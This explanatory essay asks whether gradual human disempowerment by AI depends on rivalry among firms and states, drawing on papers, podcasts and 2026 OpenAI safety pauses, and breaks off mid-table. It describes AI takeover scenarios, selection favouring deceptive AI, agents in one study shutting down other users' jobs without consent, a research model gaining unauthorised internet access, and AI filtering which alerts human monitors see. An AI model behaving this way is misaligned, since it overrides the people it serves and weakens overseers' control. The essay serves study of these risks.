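# Would AI still gradually disempower humanity if firms and states did not compete?

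## What is the gradual disempowerment argument, and where does rivalry enter it?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it. People and organisations hand work and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for reasons that seem good at the time, until the economy, the state and culture run largely without human participation. People then lose the influence that their participation gave them, perhaps permanently. Earlier writing on the dangers of AI concentrated on more abrupt events: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and an AI system with goals of its own that deceives its makers until it can overpower them.

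*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of the slower scenario. Its argument is meant to hold even if researchers achieve individual alignment, meaning that an AI system does what its user or designer intends. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI systems could faithfully serve particular people and groups while civilisation as a whole still headed towards outcomes that nobody wants. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

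Many readers take competition to be central to the argument, and they have some reason to. In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will be displaced by those who do not. If rivalry (competition among firms or among states) is the only cause of gradual disempowerment, a world without rivalry should be safe from it, but if rivalry only speeds up something that would happen anyway, a monopoly or a treaty would do little more than delay it.

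### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
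3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both of these holds weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Money influences policy, for example, and policy in turn makes more money.
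6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and possibly unable to secure their own survival.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Coffee, one of the paper's examples, is a simple case of deliberate, or "explicit", control. People like coffee and will pay for it, so farmers grow it, ships carry it and cafés brew it, without anyone directing the whole process. People's spending steers production, but only as long as they have the money. If AI-run firms earned and spent most of the income, their spending would steer production towards the chips and electricity they need.

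"Implicit" control is harder to see because no society has yet been without it. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and a company needs staff, so both must keep many people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up. Even the worst regimes depended on human beings, which gave their subjects some influence and brought the regimes down when they failed to meet basic needs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that life "can only get so bad when you're needed", and described this as the real force behind decent government, which would make elections a weaker safeguard.

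The two kinds of control reinforce each other. A person without a wage buys less coffee, and a vote counts for more when the voter could also strike. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the second point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and thinks the authors understate it. He argues that ordinary people have some influence because they can refuse to work or ultimately rebel, and that AI removes both threats. He accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs fewer than six premises. He also thinks the link between taxation and representation, which the authors stress, matters less than the loss of the power to refuse.

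How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their comforts and may grow much richer, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards zero. Growth and cheap goods can hide this change. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy is larger than ever. Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to come first and perhaps last a long time. In his account, the danger comes later, once the machine economy has doubled enough times that land or energy runs short and using an acre to support a family starts to look wasteful.

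### Where competition comes in

None of the six claims mentions competition. The claims are that if institutions come to rely less on people, people's influence weakens and the results get worse. Competition enters the argument in the separate explanation of why institutions would come to rely less on people.

Competition enters the argument in two senses that are easy to confuse. Machines compete with people, and firms and states compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence chiefly because of "more competitive machine alternatives" to them in work, decisions, art and even friendship. "Competitive" here means better or cheaper, so even an employer with no rivals may prefer the machine. Duvenaud's example of competitive pressure in the 80,000 Hours interview also uses the first sense. He says that once machines are better surgeons than people, letting a human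 surgeon take charge will look as reckless as letting a child do it. A hospital with a monopoly would face the same criticism, because the only concern is the patient's safety.

Displacing those who resist, however, does require rivals. As machines improve, an organisation that keeps humans in charge may give up some speed, money or performance. Rivalry determines whether it can survive that disadvantage. A hospital without rivals could keep its human surgeons and accept somewhat worse operations, but a hospital with many rivals might lose its patients and close if it did the same.

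Rivalry may also matter after the handover. "Gradual Disempowerment" warns that institutions which no longer need people could go on pursuing growth without regard to human welfare. A firm or state with rivals has an obvious reason to want growth, while one without them would need another motive, such as its leader's ambition. But rivalry may also have helped protect ordinary people for two or three centuries. On Duvenaud's account, Western states came to respect freedom and private property largely because doing so was the best way to grow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, adds that it was also a good way for a country to gain power over others.

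Mowshowitz suggests that it may be worth spelling out a seventh assumption, which the paper leaves unstated. The assumption is that people will increasingly set AI systems up to act on their own because that is more efficient, and that any individual, group, company or government that refuses will lose to those that accept, unless people actively coordinate to prevent it. This addition would put rivalry among the argument's stated assumptions. It also answers an objection that Mowshowitz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, in Mowshowitz's reading, assumes that humans will own and therefore control every AI.

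Later papers differ on how much competition the scenario involves. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), leaders recognise the danger and sign agreements to slow automation, but the agreements fail because any country that cheats captures the markets of those that comply. The paper also gives reasons for inaction that don't depend on other countries cheating. Automation at first makes life better, and by the time people see the pattern, switching the systems off would mean collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents, who need not be rivals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, often rational ones, at every scale from the individual upwards, which would also fit a world without rivalry.

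### Ten reasons to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues name ten drivers, or reasons why people or institutions would replace human participation with AI. Four concern the economy. *Competitive pressure* comes directly from rivalry, because a firm whose managers insist on approving every decision falls behind a firm that lets AI decide. *Scalability* comes from the technology itself. A person takes years to train, whereas the owner of an AI system can copy it almost at once and run as many copies as the hardware allows. A monopolist would profit from this too, though perhaps with less urgency.

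*Governance gaps* open when firms adopt AI faster than legislators and regulators can respond. Rivalry may widen these gaps, because a race speeds up adoption and because governments may hold back rules for fear of driving industry abroad. *Anticipatory disinvestment* means that people and institutions stop spending on human skills because they expect AI to make the skills worthless, which leaves workers weaker when the AI arrives. In Duvenaud's version from the interview, investors ask why they should put money into universities when machines promise a better return. Investors compete with one another, but a planning ministry with no competitor could make the same calculation.

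The argument identifies three drivers of disempowerment in culture. AI can offer company, attention and entertainment at almost no cost (*abundant social resources*). Societies have not yet developed the habits and norms that would protect them from harmful machine-made culture (*missing cultural antibodies*). Each person who moves to an AI-run medium makes it harder for others to stay away (*network effects*). Lonely people would welcome a cheap companion even if only one company made it. Rivalry among the makers could still matter, by making the companions more seductive and leaving less time for norms to form.

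The remaining three apply to the state. *Geopolitical competition* is explicitly a form of rivalry, because a government that keeps people in its chain of command fears a neighbour that has automated. *Administrative efficiency* is the appeal of cheaper and faster public services. It would exist even in a world with only one country, although pressure on the budget may come partly from military spending and from capital that can move abroad. *Enhanced control* is the power over a population that rulers gain from automated surveillance, policing and persuasion. The opponents rulers fear here are domestic, so no treaty between states would remove them.

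Only two of the ten drivers, then, explicitly mention rivalry. We can't infer much from that count, because one strong driver can outweigh eight weak ones, and a driver can depend on rivalry without mentioning it, as governance gaps may. We need to ask whether each driver would still push toward disempowerment, and how hard, if holding back did not mean losing to a rival. That is partly an empirical question, since monopolies, unopposed bureaucracies and private individuals already choose whether to delegate.

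### The levels at which competition occurs

Competition also happens at several levels, and ending it at one may not end it at the others. AI developers race to build the strongest systems. Firms that use AI, most of which will never train a model, compete for customers and capital. States compete for wealth and security.

Individuals and officials compete too, for jobs, votes, promotions and attention. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the causes of disempowerment, describes people using AI to send applications, which increases the number of applications but not the number of applicants. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know what they are doing, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving everyone involved a loyal AI assistant would not change what attracts views.

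At the last level, the competitors are ideas, styles and ideologies rather than people. They spread or die out according to how well they catch on, and AI systems may come to compete in a similar way. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines a world whose main inhabitants and decision-makers are digital minds that can copy themselves easily and be modified to suit their tasks better. Under uncontrolled competition, the variants that work best would multiply, and their goals could shift over generations until they led to a world that almost nobody at the start would have chosen. This is an example of selection pressure, which makes less competitive actors or practices shrink or vanish, whatever anyone intends.

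Assadi's main historical example of selection pressure among human groups is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers won the fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers. Assadi calls this kind of result an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen.

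### Two worlds without rivalry

Assadi says that any one of three conditions could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or defence so much stronger than attack that local communities can safely ignore their competitors. The two worlds that matter most for the gradual disempowerment argument resemble the first two conditions but don't match them exactly.

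With a *single dominant developer*, one company or state project is so far ahead in AI that no rival constrains its choices. This falls well short of world government, because a dominant company could sell its models to thousands of firms that still compete for customers and to states that keep arming. For rivalry among firms and states to end as well, the developer would have to turn its lead into control over markets or territory.

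In the world of *effective coordination*, the leading states or firms make an agreement and keep it, so that no party gains by handing over more control. A treaty that limited only the training of new models would not be enough, because ministries and companies could still hand their decisions to existing models. Mowshowitz expects an agreement on the use of AI to be far harder to reach than one on its development. Effective coordination does not require an end to all competition, however. Assadi points out that people may deliberately keep markets and elections in a future they have chosen, because a competition set up for a purpose differs from one that nobody can leave.

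| Level of competition | Single dominant developer | Effective coordination |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ends | Ends as a reason to hand over control |
| Firms using AI | Continues, unless the developer takes over their markets | Continues as ordinary commerce; ends as a reason to hand over control if the agreement binds firms |
| States | Continues, unless the developer's lead becomes military or political dominance | Ends as a reason to hand over control among the parties; may continue with outsiders |
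| Individuals and officials | Continues, including inside the dominant project | Continues |
| Ideas and AI systems | Continues, though one developer shapes most of the AI systems | Continues, unless the agreement covers how AI systems vary and spread |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the AI race to five conditions, including the presence of several players, and considers merging all the most powerful AI development into one global project, either a regulated monopoly or an international consortium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a body with that much authority a "singleton". The paper also warns that merging might be worse than the race, because it would replace a failure of coordination with a concentration of power.

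In both worlds, it also matters whether the monopoly or treaty arrives before or after most of the handover. Assadi notes that competition can change what the competitors value, so a later decision to stop it would reflect values that competition had already shaped. Duvenaud worries that people have a great deal of influence now but little ability to coordinate, and that as AI improves they may gain the ability while losing the influence. Kulveit and colleagues include international coordination among their remedies. Duvenaud suggests that the only stable good outcomes involve a strong global form of it, but adds that a badly designed version could lock the world into something terrible.

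### Handing over, taking back, and who loses

Discussions of gradual disempowerment often conflate three questions: whether people would hand over control, whether they could take it back, and who would lose it. Rivalry affects the answer to each differently.

Patients rely on doctors and voters rely on civil servants, but they keep ways to change the rules or replace the people. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they never again have a realistic means of restoring it, so a temporary or reversible handover does not count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* leads to much the same test, because it defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set goals and to *reset* them. Mowshowitz adds that the point after which no plausible way back remains may come years before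 the final harm, and may pass with few people noticing.

Rivalry makes it dangerous to take back control from AI, since a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched. Without rivals that danger would recede, but other obstacles would be just as hard to overcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement" in which markets and infrastructure come to depend on AI as cities depend on the power grid, people's livelihoods rely on systems that nobody can switch off without serious disruption, and people have lost the skills they would need to take back control.

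Two outcomes differ in who loses influence. In *power concentration*, most people lose influence while a few keep theirs or gain more. In *total disempowerment*, everyone loses it, including those at the top of states and companies. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws a related contrast between a group that uses AI to seize power from everyone else and a world that AI has made too complex for any human to understand or shape. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* adds the case in which every actor is trapped in a contest that none of them wanted, such as an endless arms race. People could live well or badly under either outcome, since a population can be prosperous without having any influence.

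For total disempowerment, even the owners of the machines would have to lose control, and the argument needs an explanation of how that would happen. Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held the land and the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still missed most of the new wealth. Similarly, kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. The analogy is suggestive, but the aristocrats were displaced by other humans with their own claims and ambitions. For the owners of AI to be displaced, AI systems would have to acquire something similar, or the owners would have to stop understanding what they own. Duvenaud concedes that there is no decisive argument against people keeping some small income forever. Much less has to be shown to argue that power would become concentrated. With a single dominant developer,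 it is concentrated from the start, and under a treaty much depends on who wrote the terms.

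## How does rivalry push firms and states to hand control to AI?

The worry that people do not steer their own technology is much older than AI. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several scholars wrote about technology as if it had a will of its own. Lewis Mumford described a "Machine" that people serve as cogs. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under pressure to adopt whatever works most efficiently. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote of technology as autonomous, and also described mechanisms that would operate in a world without rivals. Later sociologists and historians objected that nobody could find this force, and that a close look at how the bicycle or the aeroplane developed shows only people with competing ideas and interests.

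*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, proposes military and economic competition as the cause missing from theories of technological determinism. Opponents of determinism say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose their resources to it. This can happen even if nobody wants the result and technology has no will of its own.

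The theory leaves room for choice, because competition acts at several levels. What one person builds on a given day is mostly up to that person. An artistic movement that wants to spread needs money and must not offend too many other groups. A whole way of life needs enough resources to support itself and enough strength to survive its neighbours, and a society that manages both can still ruin its environment. The timescale matters too, since wars are common over a thousand years but rare in the history of any one workshop. Dafoe thinks these different levels explain why scholars who study technology up close tend to see human decisions, while those who study centuries see patterns that look inevitable.

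Dafoe's main case is Japan, which once made firearms but gave them up under the Tokugawa rulers, who governed for 200 to 250 years. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country forgot how. This lasted until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to return with more. Within about 15 years a revolution had replaced the regime, and the new one set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

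The case also shows that the mechanism works only if rivals can reach the society that refuses, and the sea kept Japan's rivals away for a long time. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, points out that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. The thing refused also has to matter in the contest. Giving up guns exposed Japan to conquest, which giving up a style of painting would not have done. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still carry weight in domestic politics. He also describes a milder case, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, in which Britain kept small local power systems that suited its idea of democracy until a world war made their extra cost too high and the country moved to a national grid.

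Some statistical evidence supports the claim about states. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states and competition between them is higher. Changes in the spread of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which fits the idea that rivalry causes faster adoption and not the reverse. But the finding is only about speed, and countries that adopt a technology more slowly may still end up using it just as much.

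Dafoe's mechanism does not by itself imply that people lose control. Japan adopted steamships and cannon, but Japanese people commanded them. The mechanism leads to gradual disempowerment only if keeping humans in control is also a competitive disadvantage, as lacking steamships was.

### From handicap to displacement

In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment argument, one participant illustrated the cost of human control with two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A spends half on one human and half on five AI workers, while Company B spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors would back B, which could cut its prices and eventually drive A out of business.

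But the human's wage matters less as the companies grow. If A kept its one human and both companies spent $1 million a month, A would have 995 AI workers to B's 1,000, a gap of half a percent. Growth does less to reduce the effect of delay. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a board that takes a week to decide holds up 995 workers for as long as it held up five. So the disadvantage of human control depends less on how many people an organisation keeps than on how many decisions have to wait for them.

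Firms and states may hand control to AI because they fear losing to rivals, before any of them has lost. Dafoe calls this kind of process "vicarious selection", a term from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel instead of building aeroplanes and seeing which ones crash. Similarly, managers and ministers imagine what will happen to a slow firm or a weak state and change course in advance. Dafoe grants that this makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can always attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or national greatness. Because leaders act on predictions, rivalry can also lead to a handover where keeping humans in control would be only a small disadvantage, if leaders overestimate that disadvantage. A firm that delegates too early may discover its mistake only after it has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work.

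Firms and states that don't follow their rivals in handing control to AI lose customers, capital or territory to those that do. If every cautious firm closes, the average firm becomes less cautious, even though no manager has changed their mind.

### The production web

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, includes a story about competition driving companies to automate. Competing software companies sell management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can run their staff directly. A version for engineers follows, which can also improve the management tools, and within a few years software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first life improves in almost every country. Goods are cheap,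 and many of those who lose their jobs leave with generous payments. Some companies insist on keeping people at the centre of the business, but they cannot match the prices of their automated competitors. Eventually nearly every company has either automated fully or closed.

Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing then begin to trade with each other, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web", which can run without input from anyone outside it. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by copying human executives. If the web later starts to use up things that people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen, people will already depend on it for food and medical care, so they might not dare to shut it down even if they all agree that somebody should.

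Rivalry is essential only in the middle of this story. The first managers adopt the tools because they are profitable, as a monopolist's managers might. In between, competition eliminates the firms that refused the tools, and with them the working alternative people could have returned to. At the end, people cannot leave because they depend on the web, whether or not its companies still compete. Critch and Russell deliberately leave open how people fail to notice the change or act on it. They also say little about shareholders, who would presumably still own these companies and might ask about the oxygen supply.

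Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the same reasoning to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variants, a way of passing on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions without genes. Developers make many versions, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest, in cycles far shorter than a human generation. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He also argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones.

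This argument is weaker if people do the selecting. People breed dogs, for example, and dogs have become friendly to people. If customers decide which AI systems get copied, selection should favour whatever customers notice and like, and a system that cheats its owner would find few buyers. Hendrycks' conclusion follows more easily where buyers can't see the trait, or where they see it and buy anyway because a competitor will. Hendrycks also doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and proposes designing the motives of AI systems with care, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

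### How fast would a handicap matter?

How much an organisation loses by keeping people in charge depends on how large the handicap is and how long it lasts. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates this.

Suppose human-led organisations hold 90% of the world's resources and AI-run organisations hold 10%. If the human-led group's annual growth rate is lower by a constant *d*, the ratio of its resources to the AI-run group's after *t* years is 9 × e^(−dt). With *d* at 5%, the ratio falls to about 3.3 after 20 years, which leaves the human-led group with 77% of resources, and the two groups are equal after 44 years. If the human-led group grows more slowly for only the first two years, it keeps about 89%.

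| Yearly handicap | Share after 20 years | Years until the share is 50% | Share if the handicap ends after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 220 | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 44 | 89% |
| 25% | 6% | 9 | 85% |

If its handicap is permanent, the human-led group always loses in the end, but that may take a long time. With a 5% handicap, it would still hold a tenth of all resources after 88 years. It would hold most of them during the first decades, and could use that majority to pass laws against the practices that put it at a disadvantage. With a 25% handicap, it would lose its majority within nine years. A temporary handicap does much less damage at any of these rates.

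The formula leaves out force. It assumes that the two groups grow side by side, trading with or ignoring each other, and that the smaller group's share never reaches zero. But a group with a 40% share might lose everything if the larger group can conquer it.

### Is the cost permanent, and must the loser vanish?

Readers of Kulveit and colleagues' paper disagreed about both points in the online discussion. A defender of the argument proposed a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power after a week survives. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

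A sceptic asked why only one team could survive. If both can, the important questions are how much ground the cautious team loses in a week and whether it keeps losing ground. The sceptic also thought that the condition need not be much of a handicap. If an AI system reliably does what its owners want, they can ask it to make *them* as powerful as possible in the long run. It can then expand exactly as the other team's AI does, leave the question of what to do with the gains until later, and use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep its people alive. Writers on AI safety call the general idea that people with one set of goals can copy whatever strategy works for people with another the "strategy-stealing assumption".

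Participants disagreed about how small that fraction is. One estimated that feeding everyone now costs around 1% of world output, and expected that share to fall as output grew. Another replied that food is a low bar, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take closer to all of today's output. Growth would eventually reduce that share too, but the cautious team would bear the cost during the years when the race was closest.

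The sceptic then considered a case where nobody has yet solved alignment. Two companies race, and the careful one starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If it simply raced, it would win half the time. If it stops for a month to make its AI trustworthy, it wins only when it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the careful company wins with a trustworthy AI in one race out of six. That is a third of its chance of winning by simply racing, which is a large loss, but one it takes only once. The sceptic added that a careful company beaten this way would have lost to a reckless competitor with a misaligned AI, which is a different disaster from gradual disempowerment.

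The defender expected safety to keep slowing careful developers down. Even when an AI system is trustworthy, good evidence that it is may be very expensive, and companies that settle for saying theirs seems fine will release sooner. An obedient AI might also tell its owners that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but that an aligned successor will let them win. Owners under pressure could well accept. If they accept seven such offers in a row, the chance that the latest system is still aligned falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In the calculation above, the sceptic expected something like the two-year handicap and the defender expected the permanent one.

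The sceptic and the defender disagree partly about what being in charge means. The sceptic is content for AI to make the decisions as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits. This takes little of the owners' time, because they need not review anything. The defender means that people reach informed decisions themselves, which takes time at every decision for as long as the organisation exists. The sceptic's kind of control is also weaker. Shareholders who never look inside a company must take its reports on trust, so the sceptic's case depends heavily on the assumption that the AI is honest with them. The sceptic also defended this kind of control only as an answer to total disempowerment, not to power concentration.

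One of the paper's authors accepted that an AI truly loyal to one person might find that person a way out of a destructive race, but worried that competition operates on many levels, including within a single state. Suppose a government installs an AI slightly more capable than any human. Some officials want it to care about world peace, and others want it to put the country first. They struggle over its instructions, and the AI ends up with muddled ones that favour the growth of one power structure while everyone else permanently loses influence. The author thinks the main question is how hard it is to coordinate, because people might clearly see a damaging trap and still walk into it.

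### Would a loyal agent for each person be enough?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests a small version of this worry. It gives groups of simulated people a scarce resource to share, and compares having a single AI agent act for the whole group with giving each person their own agent, where the agents can message each other. In its 77 scenarios, researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for merging code, patients share a clinic's calendar, or a group shares a food order or a booking. In one of the computing scenarios, four users want 288 million tokens (the units of text that models produce) from a budget of 100 million.

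The single agent did better in every setting. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models Paliskara and colleagues tested, and the most effective remedy they found for the teams.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% of the best achievable value | 30% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value beats the single agent for groups of 4 and 8 |
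| Code-merging queue | 92% of the best achievable value | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled fully | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Group order or booking | Honours one person's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often as the single agent | A block on paying before reading messages, combined with notes on each item and acknowledgements from its owner, rescues 79% of failed attempts |

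Some of the behaviour looks like rivalry. In the computing test, agents built on GPT and Qwen models often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A customer who looked only at results would therefore often prefer the model that interferes, which weakens the hope that customers will select for considerate AI.

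Much of the shortfall, though, came from disorganisation. In groups of sixteen, only 10% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 did anything, against 66% in groups of four. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had often not read it before paying. A lead with no jobs of its own, a stated order of priority, or stricter booking instructions closed the gap or reversed it in three of the four settings. These remedies are simple, but someone has to be in a position to impose them, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead is not always available where many people's agents run into one another.

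*Worse Together* measures how well groups of agents serve people, not how much control the people keep, and the researchers built the scenarios so that useful compromises were possible. Results can be worse when agents see and pursue only their own rewards. In a simulated orchard in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), such agents used up the shared resource in every trial. In a companion task that required them to keep a river clean, one agent reasoned that it could pick apples while the others cleaned. Both studies support the claim that people would still compete if everyone had a loyal agent. They also show a practical reason to hand everything to one agent, which would make that agent, and whoever controls it, very powerful.

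### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

The strong form of the claim about AI developers is that a firm will fall behind and disappear if it accepts a burden to keep AI under control and its rivals do not. OpenAI, one of the leading firms, accepted such a burden in 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It slowed down because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

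A two-week pause happens once, but other safety measures use resources repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The extra computing for monitoring came at an awkward time, because heavy use of Astra had already led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

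OpenAI's competitors kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but neither was stopping, and the leading developers had signed a joint letter about "pacing" the frontier. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, although Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. A company under no pressure from its rivals would have had little reason to want them to stop too.

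OpenAI then stopped again without them, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. By November OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

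So rivalry did not dictate what OpenAI did, at least over a few months. That is a short time for displacement to show. In the illustration above, a 5% handicap lasting half a year would reduce a 90% share to about 89.8%. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Former researchers had issued public warnings, employees had resigned, and another incident could have damaged customers' trust. Companies can benefit from caution when failures are sudden and public, but gradual disempowerment would give them far less reason to pause, because no single event would alert their staff or customers.

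To contain the cost, OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models. Detectors already inspect every token that a monitored model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which alert staff to the most likely breaches. If staff cannot tell within 30 minutes whether an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff can still stop a run, but AI systems determine which runs they hear about. A company in a hurry has good reason to prefer this to human monitoring.

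## Would people hand decisions to AI without rivals to fear?

A company with no reason to hurry might also let AI sort its security alerts, because reading them is dull and software does it faster and without getting tired. People could lose control through convenience in this way, handing over decisions by choice because AI makes them more easily or better than they would.

People might hand decisions to AI for convenience even with no competitor to fear. Competition would penalize them for holding back, but without it they could stop as soon as they disliked where things were heading. So anyone who argues that convenience would lead to disempowerment has to explain why people wouldn't stop.

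### Comfort, sleepwalking and changing goals

In E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops", everyone lives underground in a small room where buttons summon food, music, medical care and conversation with distant friends. One system, the Machine, serves the whole planet, so it has no competitors, and Peking looks just like Shrewsbury. A Central Committee still announces new developments, but Forster writes that it no more causes them than kings caused the wars of their time.

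Forster's explanation is that humanity, "in its desire for comfort, had over-reached itself". Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music begins to jar and the bath water to smell, people complain, then get used to it. They can't live without the Machine, so they die when it stops. Force also helps keep people in the system. The authorities kill infants who look likely to grow too strong, and threaten rebels with expulsion to the surface.

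The story is fiction, but Langdon Winner's work on technology suggests two reasons why real people might not stop in time. Winner called the first "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People think of a tool as something they pick up, use and put down, so they judge it by whether it does the job and pay little attention to how it changes their lives. Winner compared adopting a technology to signing a contract "the terms of which are revealed only after the signing". A manager who asks AI to draft a letter has not decided that the firm should stop employing people who can write letters, but a few years of such requests could have that result.

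In "reverse adaptation", Winner's other concept, people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. An organisation built around a technology may look for missions that suit it, encourage the needs it serves, or find a crisis that justifies its growth. An imaginary rival could serve as that crisis just as well as a real one. Similarly, a school that buys software to mark essays might start setting the kind of essay that the software marks well. Marking would become quicker and more consistent, and teachers would have fewer and fewer reasons to complain.

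Sleepwalking explains why people might not notice a loss, and reverse adaptation explains why those who do notice might not mind. Reverse adaptation is harder to test because people also change their goals for good reasons, as many do after learning to read, so a change of goals doesn't prove harm. Researchers need some sign, such as regret, that people would reject the change if they saw it clearly.

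### What people ask a chatbot to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of people handing decisions to AI in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view and they send it anyway, they are disempowered to some degree by this definition, even though they could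 have written it themselves.

A chat rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such a loss. A small model removed conversations to which the question hardly applied, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of the human raters' more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

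| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
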